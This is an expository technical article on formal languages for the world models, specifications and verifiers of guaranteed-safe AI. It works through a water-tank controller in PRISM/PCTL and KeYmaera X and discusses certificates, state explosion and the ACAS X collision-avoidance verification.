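# Formal languages for the world models and specifications of guaranteed-safe AI

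## What guaranteed-safe AI asks of a formal language

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers release an AI system only with a proof that it meets a written safety requirement, or with a proven upper limit on the probability that it won't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name and a common definition in their position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object to relying on testing, which can find failures but cannot establish that none remain. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They want AI held to the standard of other safety-critical industries, where a developer has to state the assumptions needed to deduce that a system stays below a required level of risk, and a regulator can then dispute those assumptions.

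The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm. A verifier is a procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI system can be opaque as long as the verifier can still establish this. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong, and even level 8 requires that people can tell from a finite run how much of the system's behaviour remains unexamined.

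A person or an AI system has to write the world model and the specification in some language, and the choice of language determines what they can express and how hard verification is.

### A tank, a pump and a controller

A water tank holds 100 litres and starts with 90 in it. A pump adds 4 litres a minute while it runs. Once a minute, an AI controller reads the level and switches the pump on if the level is below 88 litres and off otherwise. People draw between 0 and 3 litres a minute, with unknown probabilities. Each "off" command fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and the pump then runs for that minute. The specification is that the probability of an overflow within 60 readings is at most 1 in 10,000.

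This controller follows a one-line rule, though a real one might be a large neural network. The setting is realistic enough, since Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications.

In the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, a world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Write x for the level in litres and d for the amount that people draw in the coming minute. Then the tank's world model m is

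m(x, on) = { x + 4 − d with probability 1 : 0 ≤ d ≤ 3 }

m(x, off) = { x − d with probability 0.999, x + 4 − d with probability 0.001 : 0 ≤ d ≤ 3 }

Each value of d gives one distribution, and the braces denote the set of all these distributions. In the same definition, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of controller and world model. Here that number is the upper probability of overflow, which is the largest probability that any pattern of demand can produce. The controller passes if the verifier shows that this number is at most 0.0001.

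Without the world model, a verifier could still prove that the controller commands "off" at every reading of 88 litres or more, but it could prove nothing about whether water ends up on the floor.

### Why plain English is not enough

Any language for the world models and specifications of guaranteed-safe AI needs a syntax and a semantics. *Meaningful Modeling* (Harel and Rumpe, 2004) describes the syntax as the rules for what one may write, and the semantics as a domain of well-understood objects with a mapping that assigns one of them to each expression. Readers easily overlook the mapping because they supply it from habit. For example, a programmer reads "X = X + Y" as an instruction to update X, while an algebra student reads it as a claim that Y is zero. The mapping has to be explicit for a computer, which can't supply it from habit.

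English lacks a fixed mapping of this kind. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a trial in which language models translated 112 aerospace requirements from English into linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". One requirement was for a control system to begin adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. The model translated this as "eventually", which a system satisfies even if it waits an hour; the right operator was "at the next step". With a plain prompt, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the experts' formula on 43.8% of the requirements. A method that first broke each sentence into a tree raised this to 88.4%, and the remaining errors came from ambiguity in the requirements. Newer models translate better, but no translator can recover a deadline that is missing from the requirement.

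A wrong formula can also look right. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that several language models often reversed the if-then in one requirement, so the formula was true in cases that violated the requirement. In the tank example, suppose the requirement is "whenever the level is 88 litres or more, the controller commands off", but the formula states that whenever the controller commands "off", the level is 88 litres or more. A controller that never commands "off" satisfies this formula and floods the room. Someone who sees only the English sentence and the verifier's verdict can't catch the error, but someone who can read the formula might. In a case study cited in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), GPT-5 similarly produced formal models that usually had correct syntax, but their semantic accuracy remained unresolved.

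Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, with natural-language text interpreted by a black-box AI at level 2. They concede that formal specifications have their own difficulty. "Overflow" is easy to define, but "harm" has borderline cases on which people disagree, and a measurable proxy for it may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

### Why a black-box simulator is not enough

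The corresponding shortcut for the world model is to train a neural network on records of the tank and use it to predict what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues put such a simulator at level 1 of 5. It may predict well, but it is unclear what else one can conclude from that.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces to see which law it would extrapolate. The law did not resemble Newton's, and it changed with the slice of data. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), found that transformers do learn the Newtonian model when a few general biases are built in, such as spatial smoothness and a short context that confines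 the network to recent positions. The failure therefore came from the network's design rather than from a limit of neural networks in general. But researchers could tell the good model from the bad one because Newton had already written the law down, and nobody has done that for most of the environments in which an AI system might act.

Average accuracy is also the wrong test for a model that a planner will search. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that optimisation tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so the planner tends to choose actions where the model is wrong. The survey adds that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how it generalises. Those assumptions are much harder to present to an auditor.

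These requirements allow world models to be learned, as long as the learned knowledge ends up in a suitable form. Dalrymple and colleagues place machine-learned models at levels 2 and 3 if they take the form of causal models that people can test or audit, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable".

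### Certificates and sound abstractions

Once the model and the specification have fixed meanings, the verifier needs a certificate, a mathematical object whose validity implies the property in question and which is easier to check than to find. For the tank, it could be a table that gives an upper limit on the probability of overflow for each level and each number of readings left. The checker visits each entry once. Entries for levels above 100 litres must be 1. Every other entry must be at least zero if no readings are left, and otherwise at least the probability-weighted average of the entries that can follow it, whatever people draw in that minute. The entry for 90 litres and 60 readings must be at most 0.0001. An untrusted AI system can fill in the table, because the checker accepts only a valid one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be as small as a few hundred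 lines of human-written code.

However, the level can take infinitely many values, and a table can list only finitely many. A common solution is a sound abstraction, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the detailed one. For example, the simpler model could group the levels into bands two litres wide. With the pump off, a tank that holds between 90 and 92 litres ends the minute somewhere between 87 and 92, so the banded model must allow it to end in any of three bands. The model allows this even for a tank at 91.9 litres, which cannot fall below 88 in one minute. This extra behaviour may make a safe tank look unsafe, but it can never make an unsafe tank look safe, so a safety proof about the bands also holds for the exact levels. Fixing the demand at 1.5 litres a minute would simplify the model too, but it would exclude nights when nobody opens a tap, and a proof about the simpler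 model would not cover those nights.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The pump fault is stochastic, meaning that known probabilities govern it, but the demand is subject to Knightian uncertainty, meaning that no single probability can be assigned to it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where it is not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

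Nondeterminism lets a modeller represent such ignorance. The modeller leaves a choice open, and a proof must hold for every option. The word does not mean "random" here. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism for human behaviour, since they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of them perhaps stochastic, and the verifier would check the specification against every one. The tank example models the people at the taps this way.

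One might object that a sensible person just picks a probability. Knight himself granted that someone facing a single decision does turn an opinion into odds and acts on them as on any others. For a guarantee this is too generous. Suppose the modeller makes every demand from 0 to 3 litres equally likely, afresh each minute. The resulting bound then leans on an average draw of 1.5 litres a minute, and it gives little comfort on the night with no demand. The opposite simplification fails as well. If the model treats the pump fault as an open choice, every "off" command might fail, the tank can certainly overflow, and no useful bound is provable. Both kinds of uncertainty have to live in one model without turning into each other. (A finer tool than the bare open choice is the credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions all treated as possible, which the language IMP builds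 on.)

The model itself may also be wrong. Critics may say that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, an ε of one in a million per minute adds up to about 6 in 100,000 over 60 minutes, more than half of what the specification allows. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would itself show that accurate models are possible. That seems right, but such a model could be inside a neural network where nobody can read it, so the argument doesn't show that people can have an accurate model in a language suited to proof.

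### Five demands

Harel and Rumpe observe that a semantic domain fixes which concepts exist for a language at all. The tank needs a fairly crowded one.

The language must be able to express continuous change. Water moves between readings, but the controller acts only at them, so the tank is a hybrid system, which mixes continuous change with discrete switches. The level could reach the brim between readings, so a model that contains only the readings needs a separate argument that it has not missed such an event.

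The language must be able to express probabilities, because the specification is a limit on a probability. A language that can only classify events as possible or impossible could state that the tank never overflows, but that would be false, since enough failed commands will fill it.

For the reasons above, the language must represent ignorance separately from chance. It must also be able to put "for every" before "the probability", because the claim is that for every pattern of demand, the probability of overflow is small.

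In a compositional language, the meaning of a whole is computed from the meanings of its parts, as the value of a sum is computed from the values of its terms. Proofs can be divided the same way. In the system of tank, pump and controller, one proof might establish that the pump never adds more than 4 litres a minute, and another that the controller commands "off" at 88 litres and above. If engineers replaced the controller, they would need a new proof only for that part. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many AI components have no formal specification of their own, so the verifier has to infer what each part must guarantee to the others.

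Finally, machines must be able to check the statements, and people must be able to read them. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit both. Some evidence suggests that a readable form helps. In the aerospace trial, 13 of the 112 translated formulas had the wrong meaning, and engineers corrected all 13 within ten minutes once they could see each one drawn as a tree.

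## Finite Markov models and temporal-logic specifications in PRISM

PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a model with finitely many states. Its modelling language is also called PRISM. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, call the language a de facto standard, and other checkers such as Storm also accept it. It is a sensible baseline for guaranteed-safe AI because it separates known probabilities from choices left open, and checking is automatic. However, the modeller has to represent every quantity with finitely many values, even a continuous one such as water level.

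### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov chain consists of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. If people drew exactly 1 litre every minute, the tank would be a Markov chain. From 90 litres it would go to 89 with probability 0.999 and to 93, after a pump failure, with probability 0.001.

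A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a children's board game in which a die decides most moves, but one face lets the player pick any fruit. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and fixing one turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

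Unlike the game's player, who wants the best policy, a verifier looks for the worst one. In the tank example, the actions are the amounts that people may draw, and a policy is a pattern of demand, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The AI controller has no choices left because its rule is part of the model. A neural network could replace this rule if the modeller ran it once at each whole-litre reading and copied its outputs into the model. This would not work for a controller that reads camera images, because it has far too many possible inputs.

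If the modeller also left the controller's commands open, to search for a good controller, an MDP would no longer be enough. Its worst case is taken over all the open choices together, so it would combine the worst demand with the worst controller. Stochastic games solve this by assigning the choices to separate players, and PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, checks such games.

### The tank in PRISM's notation

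A model in PRISM consists of modules, each with its own variables and a set of commands. A command has a guard, which is a condition on the variables, followed by one or more updates with their probabilities. A prime marks a variable's next value. With whole-litre levels and one step per minute, the tank looks like this:

```
mdp

module tank
  level : [0..104] init 90;

  // below 88 litres: pump on, people draw 0, 1, 2 or 3
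  [] level<88 -> (level'=level+4);
  [] level<88 -> (level'=level+3);
  [] level<88 -> (level'=level+2);
  [] level<88 -> (level'=level+1);

  // otherwise: pump off, which fails with probability 0.001
  [] level>=88 & level<=100 -> 0.999:(level'=level)   + 0.001:(level'=level+4);
  [] level>=88 & level<=100 -> 0.999:(level'=level-1) + 0.001:(level'=level+3);
  [] level>=88 & level<=100 -> 0.999:(level'=level-2) + 0.001:(level'=level+2);
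  [] level>=88 & level<=100 -> 0.999:(level'=level-3) + 0.001:(level'=level+1);

  // after an overflow nothing changes
  [] level>100 -> true;
endmodule

label "overflow" = level>100;
```

The plus signs separate random outcomes. The choice among lines with the same guard is left open, and the model assigns no probabilities to it. To make all four draws equally likely, a modeller would merge the four lines into one with eight outcomes, but the model would then no longer represent ignorance about demand. The square brackets can hold an action name, and modules that share an action name must take that step together.

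Rounding to whole litres leaves out draws such as 1.5 litres, so this model is not a sound abstraction of the real tank, and a proof about the model does not automatically apply to the tank. The calculation below shows that the worst case is the same for this tank, but in general the modeller would need an argument or a coarser model that covers fractional amounts.

### The specification in PCTL

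Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, combines statements about time with limits on probability. Its temporal operators describe a single run of the model: X means "at the next step", U means "until", F means "at some point" and G means "always". The operator P then compares the probability of such runs with a fixed number. The tank's specification takes one line:

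```
P<=0.0001 [ F<=60 "overflow" ]
```

In an MDP, this formula is true only if the limit holds under every policy. This matches the tank's requirement that, for every pattern of demand, the probability of overflow stays within the limit. Given the query `Pmax=? [ F<=60 "overflow" ]` instead, the checker returns the worst-case probability.

Small changes to the formula matter a great deal. Without "<=60", the worst-case probability is 1, because if nobody ever draws water, enough pump failures eventually accumulate. PCTL also allows one probability statement inside another:

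```
P>=1 [ G (level>=96 => P>=0.9 [ F<=10 level<96 ]) ]
```

This specification requires that whenever the level reaches 96 litres, it falls below 96 again within ten minutes with probability at least 0.9. The tank violates the specification because people may draw no water during those ten minutes.

### Computing the worst case

Let Vₖ(x) be the largest probability of overflow from level x with k readings left. It is 1 for every level above 100, and V₀(x) is 0 for every other level. With d ranging over 0, 1, 2 and 3, the remaining values follow from those with one reading fewer:

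Vₖ(x) = max over d of Vₖ₋₁(x + 4 − d), if x is below 88

Vₖ(x) = max over d of [ 0.999 · Vₖ₋₁(x − d) + 0.001 · Vₖ₋₁(x + 4 − d) ], if x is from 88 to 100

The maximum handles the open choice and the weighted average handles chance. The checker fills in all levels for k = 1, then for k = 2, and so on up to 60. A few of the values are:

| Readings left | From 98 litres | From 94 litres | From 90 litres |
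|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001999 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.002997 | 0.000003 | 0.000000001 |
| 60 | 0.0583 | 0.0017 | 0.0000328 |

The last entry is the answer, about 3.3 in 100,000, so the specification holds.

One can confirm this by hand. The controller commands "on" only below 88 litres, so a working pump never lifts the level to 92. Only failures take it higher, and each adds at most 4 litres, so two failures leave it below 100. An overflow therefore needs at least three failures in 60 readings. The probability of that is at most

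1 − 0.999⁶⁰ − 60 · 0.001 · 0.999⁵⁹ − 1770 · 0.001² · 0.999⁵⁸ ≈ 0.0000328

where 1770 is the number of ways to choose two readings out of 60. If nobody draws any water, the level goes from 90 to 94, 98 and 102 on the first three failures, so this demand attains the limit. Nothing in the argument depends on whole litres, so the same figure holds for the exact tank.

The result uses about a third of the permitted risk. The previous section's allowance for a wrong world model, one in a million per minute, adds another 6 in 100,000 and brings the total to 9.3 in 100,000, just under the limit of 10. There is also little room to lengthen the horizon, since even with a perfect model the specification would hold for 87 readings but fail for 88.

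### Whether to trust the checker

The tank's query needs exactly 60 rounds of calculation. A query without a time limit has no fixed number of rounds, so the checker needs a rule for when its numbers are close enough to stop. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that for years implementations used a simple stopping rule that could return arbitrarily wrong results. Better methods narrow an upper and a lower bound around the answer, but rounding errors can still make their results wrong. Hartmanns and colleagues also constructed a small family of MDPs on which every floating-point linear-programming solver they tried gave wrong results.

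Guaranteed-safe AI needs a certificate rather than trust in a program's output. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) provides one. For upper bounds, the certificate works like the table of limits in the previous section, but it has only one number per state, so it also covers queries without a time limit. The numbers are valid if recomputing each one, by averaging over chance outcomes and taking the maximum over choices, raises none of them.

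Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method correct in the proof assistant Isabelle and generated a verified certificate checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce the certificates, which helped them find bugs in their own code. Certificates computed with floating-point numbers often fail the check because of rounding, so the team made Storm round upper bounds up and lower bounds down. The final check uses exact fractions.

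### Specifications that compare two outcomes

The tools can also handle many richer requirements. PRISM accepts formulas in linear temporal logic and in a logic for continuous-time models, as well as statements about expected quantities, such as the average number of litres pumped in an hour. Storm can compute conditional probabilities and trade-offs between several goals. In the board game, for example, Volk and colleagues asked for the longest expected game among policies that win at least 60% of the time.

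A limit on probability also has an advantage over a score to maximise, because a system can satisfy the limit completely and then has no incentive to optimise further. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of specifications. A controller that meets the tank's limit gains nothing under the specification by reducing the risk to zero.

Specifications that compare outcomes with a default are harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the tank's default is "doing nothing", so the controller always commands "off". The simplest approach is to compute the default's worst-case probability of overflow once and use it as the limit in the formula. The idle tank also starts at 90 litres and overflows after three failures if nobody draws water,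 so its worst case is the same 3.3 in 100,000. By this measure, the AI controller adds no risk.

But this compares each controller under its own worst demand. Suppose people draw 3 litres in the first minute and nothing afterwards, so both tanks fall to 87 litres. The AI controller refills its tank to 91, where three failures cause an overflow, while the idle tank stays at 87, where it takes four. The overflow probability is then about 3 in 100,000 with the AI controller and less than 1 in a million without it.

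To limit the extra risk for every demand, the modeller can put both tanks in one module, with levels `ai` and `idle` and a counter `t` for the readings. Each command then applies the same draw and the same pump fault to both:

```
P<=0.00001 [ F (t=60 & ai>100 & idle<=100) ]
```

This limits the probability that, after 60 readings, the AI's tank has overflowed and the tank with the idle pump has not. The AI controller fails this requirement because of the demand just described. Whether the failure counts against the controller depends on the default it is compared with. Here the default is an idle pump, which eventually leaves the taps dry, and a fair specification would count that as harm too.

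Unlike the original, the doubled model also contains an assumption about whether the tanks share their pump faults. If nobody draws water and the faults are shared, the tanks overflow together, so the probability that only the AI's tank overflows is zero. If the faults are independent, it is about 3.3 in 100,000. Each tank on its own behaves identically in both cases, so no PCTL formula about a single tank can distinguish them. The original MDP doesn't contain the answer to the counterfactual question of whether an overflow would have happened anyway, so the modeller has to add it.

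Plain PCTL also cannot state most hyperproperties, which are requirements on how several runs relate to one another. For example, a privacy requirement might be that an observer of the pump learns almost nothing about whether anyone is at home, so any two patterns of demand must make the pump run with nearly the same probabilities. Checking this means comparing two probabilities with each other, but PCTL can only compare one probability with a fixed number. Doubling the model does not fix this, because a policy in the doubled model can adjust one household's demand after seeing what happened in the other. This is a gap for Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, which lists both counterfactuals and hyperproperties among the forms a safety specification may take.

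### State explosion

The tank has about a hundred levels, and a checker handles it immediately. Ten such tanks have about 10²⁰ joint states, because every combination of levels is a separate state. A checker can skip combinations that never occur. This controller and pump keep each level between 85 and 104 litres, which leaves 20 values per tank and about 10¹³ combinations. Storing one eight-byte number for each combination would still take about 80 terabytes, and each state in which no tank has overflowed would have about a million possible combinations of draws.

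Published figures from 2025 and 2026 are far below that. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, checkers now very often list every state and transition in memory. In one of their examples, a model of an attack on Bitcoin, Storm built 11,475 states, merged them into 7,551 and saved the result in under three seconds. Another checker, mcsta, then answered a time-limited query in 13 seconds, while Storm's own algorithm had not finished after two minutes. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) reports that PRISM typically took 46 to 118 seconds and at least 5 gigabytes of memory on models with more than a million states. The refinement method it proposes usefully cut the slowest of these runs to 65 seconds, but it doesn't change which models are too large to check.

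Exploiting regularity helps much more. Storm can store a model as a decision diagram, a graph that shares repeated parts. For the full board game, Volk and colleagues needed only 946 nodes to represent 44,954 transitions. Storm can also merge states that behave alike, which removed 95% of the game's states. If the ten tanks are identical and only the number of tanks at each level matters, merging leaves about 20 million states instead of 10¹³. If the specification only limits the probability that any tank overflows, the joint model is unnecessary, because that probability is at most ten times the single-tank figure, or about 3.3 in 10,000. These last two savings depend on the tanks being alike or separate, so ten different tanks that feed one another may allow neither.

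### Linking models of different kinds

A second difficulty is that the parts of a system may need different kinds of model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework that links separate models without merging them into one state space. Each model has its own type, and some of its probabilities are parameters. ULTIMATE sets these parameters by checking a property of another model or by estimating them from data, and it calls PRISM or Storm for the individual checks. ARIA funds this work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

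The main example is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. A continuous-time Markov chain gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds. A discrete-time chain describes how accurately neural networks judge whether the person is content, and another describes how the robot decides which network to use. A partially observable MDP models the dressing itself. The robot sees only the networks' judgement, not the person's true state, and has to choose between dressing quickly and slowly. ULTIMATE finds the policy with the lowest probability of failure.

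Two of these models depend on each other, because the choice of network affects the accuracy, which in turn affects the choice. ULTIMATE turns such a loop into a set of equations and solves them together. When it can't derive formulas for the equations, it searches numerically for values that nearly satisfy them, which gives an approximation rather than a proven bound. It solved sample problems from five case studies in 0.03 to 3.1 seconds each on a laptop.

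For the tank, ULTIMATE could take the pump's failure probability from a separate model of the relay that switches it, or from maintenance records. The result would depend on the accuracy of that number. At 0.0015 instead of 0.001, the worst-case probability rises to 10.8 in 100,000 and the specification fails. Telling those two rates apart would take a lot of records. A single probability also doesn't show whether failures cluster. If a faulty relay stayed stuck for three minutes, one fault would be enough to flood the room, and the worst-case probability would exceed 5 in 100. To capture this, the modeller would have to add the relay's condition to the tank's state, which again multiplies the number of states.

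## Differential equations and discrete control in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems. People use it to construct proofs, and it checks every step. Its language treats levels, speeds and positions as real numbers that change continuously, so a modeller doesn't have to round them to finitely many values as in PRISM. The drawbacks are that many proofs need guidance from a person or an AI system, and that the basic language has no probabilities. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) explains differential dynamic logic, which he developed and on which the prover is based.

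### Hybrid programs

A hybrid program is a short program in which one kind of instruction is a differential equation, an equation for the rate at which a quantity changes. The language has only a few instructions:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := * | Set x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continue if Q is true, otherwise discard the run |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
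| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time, but only while Q is true |

A program's semantics is the set of pairs of start and end states that its runs connect. A start state may have one end state, many or none. The language needs no if-then-else, because a modeller can write (?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β). In any state, exactly one of the two tests passes, so only that branch can continue.

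The formula [α]P is true in a state if P is true after every run of α from that state, and ⟨α⟩P is true if P is true after at least one run. A safety claim usually has the form A → [α]P, which means that if A is true at the start, P is true at the end of every run. Because a differential equation may stop at any time, every moment along the way is the end of some run, so the claim covers those moments too.

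### The tank as a hybrid program

Without pump failures, the tank looks like this in the prover's notation, where `++` stands for ∪:

```
x = 90 ->
[{
   { ?x < 88; p := 4;  ++  ?x >= 88; p := 0; }
   d := *; ?(0 <= d & d <= 3);
   t := 0;
   { x' = p - d, t' = 1 & t <= 1 }
}*] x < 92
```

The first line inside the loop is the controller's rule, where p is the rate at which the pump adds water. Then people choose a draw d between 0 and 3 litres a minute. The clock t forces a new reading within one minute. A reading may come sooner, so the program allows more behaviour than the real tank, and a safety proof for the program also applies to the tank. The draw stays constant between readings. To let people open and close taps within the minute, a modeller can put the choice of d and the equation in an inner loop.

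A loop may repeat any number of times, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition J with three properties. J is true at the start, one pass through the loop preserves it, and it implies the goal. Here the goal itself, x < 92, serves as J. It is true at the start because 90 is less than 92, so only the middle property takes work. A rule of the logic replaces [α ∪ β]P with "[α]P and [β]P", which splits the pass into the two cases of the controller's rule:

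- **Pump on.** The level x is below 88. After s minutes, with s between 0 and 1, it is x + (4 − d)s. This is at most x + 4, which is less than 92.
- **Pump off.** The level x is at least 88 and, by the invariant, below 92. After s minutes it is x − ds, which is at most x and so still less than 92.

Both cases reduce to statements of real arithmetic, which a computer can decide. The same argument with the invariant 85 ≤ x < 92 shows that the level never falls below 85 litres either.

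The proof also works with letters in place of numbers. With a controller that switches the pump on below c litres, a pump that adds r litres a minute, and readings at most T minutes apart, a tank that starts below c + rT litres stays below that level. If readings are three minutes apart, this limit is 88 + 12 = 100 litres, so the tank still can't overflow. PRISM would have to repeat its calculation for each new set of numbers.

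### Proving facts about an equation without solving it

The tank's equation is easy to solve because the level changes at a constant rate between readings. Platzer calls solving the equations "hopeless" for serious differential equations, whose solutions are often too complicated to write down in real arithmetic. The prover can instead use a differential invariant, which is a fact it can establish from rates of change alone. For example, if one quantity starts no larger than another and never grows faster, it stays no larger.

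In the tank's first case, the claim is that x ≤ x₀ + 4t, where x₀ is the level at the last reading. Both sides are equal when t = 0. The left side then changes at the rate 4 − d and the right side at the rate 4, and d is never negative, so the claim remains true. If the tank also leaks, and leaks faster when it is fuller, the equation is harder to solve, but the proof needs only the extra fact that water doesn't leak inwards.

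Finding the right invariant can take some insight. In Platzer's example, a ball falls from height H and bounces without losing energy, and the goal is to prove that its height x never exceeds H. That goal can't serve as the invariant, because a ball at height H that is moving upwards satisfies it and breaks it a moment later. The invariant has to include the speed v:

2gx = 2gH − v²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The left side changes at the rate 2gv. Gravity changes v at the rate −g, so the right side changes at the rate −2v · (−g), which is also 2gv. The two sides therefore stay equal. A bounce reverses the sign of v, which leaves v² unchanged. Since v² is never negative, x can't exceed H. Checking this invariant takes one line of calculus, even if finding it took much longer, so an invariant makes a good certificate.

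### Relative completeness and the trusted core

A logic is sound if every formula with a proof is true, and complete if every true formula has a proof. In *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues checked the soundness proof in the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Coq. The logic is complete only in a relative sense. Platzer proved that one could derive every valid formula if one could take every true fact about differential equations as given. This means that no rules for loops, choices or tests are missing, and that the logic can always express the invariants a proof needs. Another theorem shows that, once someone proposes an invariant in real arithmetic, such as those for the tank and the ball, the logic can prove or disprove that it is an invariant of the differential equation.

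Even with these theorems, no method can find every proof, because reachability in hybrid systems is undecidable. The theorems also put no useful limit on how long a proof takes. Real arithmetic is decidable, but the time needed to decide a formula can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists". The theorems also don't show whether the model fits the world, and Platzer points out that renaming the bouncing-ball file "car" and proving it again doesn't make any car safer.

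KeYmaera X's trusted core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. Its predecessor's core had 105,000, according to *Uniform Substitution for Dynamic Logic with Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2023). The new core stores its axioms as plain formulas and has one general mechanism for replacing their symbols with concrete programs. *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (Mitsch, 2021) describes how proof search and the user interface stay outside the core and can affect a proof only through the steps the core applies. A bug in them may block a proof, but it can't make the core accept an invalid one.

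The exception is arithmetic, for which KeYmaera X calls a solver, either Mathematica or Z3, and normally trusts the answer. This is a weakness because solvers can be wrong. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022), in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, gave Mathematica a problem about a turning drone, and after 2,381 seconds it returned the wrong answer. Solvers can sometimes supply evidence that the prover can check, but Platzer reports that this works in practice only for problems of medium complexity.

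### The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the ACAS X system to warn pilots of an imminent collision and advise them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Its advice comes from a table of scores computed by optimising a Markov decision process. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied the system with its developers in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The table was too large to put into a hybrid program, and an opaque AI controller poses much the same problem. The researchers instead proved which advice is safe in which situations and then compared the table with the result.

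In simplified form, one pass of their model's loop is

(keep the current advisory ∪ (choose a new advisory; ?Safe)); a := *; {r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a & Comply}

The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration a. The horizontal distance r shrinks at a constant speed c, and the other aircraft's relative height h changes with the pilot's vertical speed v. The condition Comply requires the pilot to have reached the advised vertical speed or to be accelerating towards it at some minimum rate, typically a quarter of gravity. The theorem is that if the first advisory also passes the test Safe, the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

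To define Safe for the advice "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more", the team worked out the slowest climb that still complies, which is a parabola followed by a straight line. Every other compliant path lies above it. An intruder is therefore safe if it stays below or to the side of the danger zone along this whole path. A formula that begins "for all times t" expresses this directly and suits the proof, but evaluating it billions of times would be slow. The team therefore wrote a second formula that lists cases instead of using "for all", and used the prover to show that the two are equivalent.

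*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proofs. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, so its designers regarded many of the first alarms as false. The paper therefore calls an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

The table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. In 2015, assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, the team found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%), which are states where the table's advice failed the test although some other advice would have passed. The other 97.7% include states in which no advice passes, so they are not all safe. The 2016 paper restricts this test to the roughly 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, of which about 15 billion, or nearly 8%, are counterexamples.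 Under the safeable test, the number fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The whole comparison took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

Failing a test doesn't prove that a collision will follow, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, but some counterexamples were still alarming. In one, an aircraft was climbing towards a descending intruder 1,200 feet above it, and the two would have passed safely. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would have levelled off into the intruder's path and come within 67 feet of its altitude about 20 seconds later. The team traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve them. The developers also found another "do not climb" case independently by simulation.

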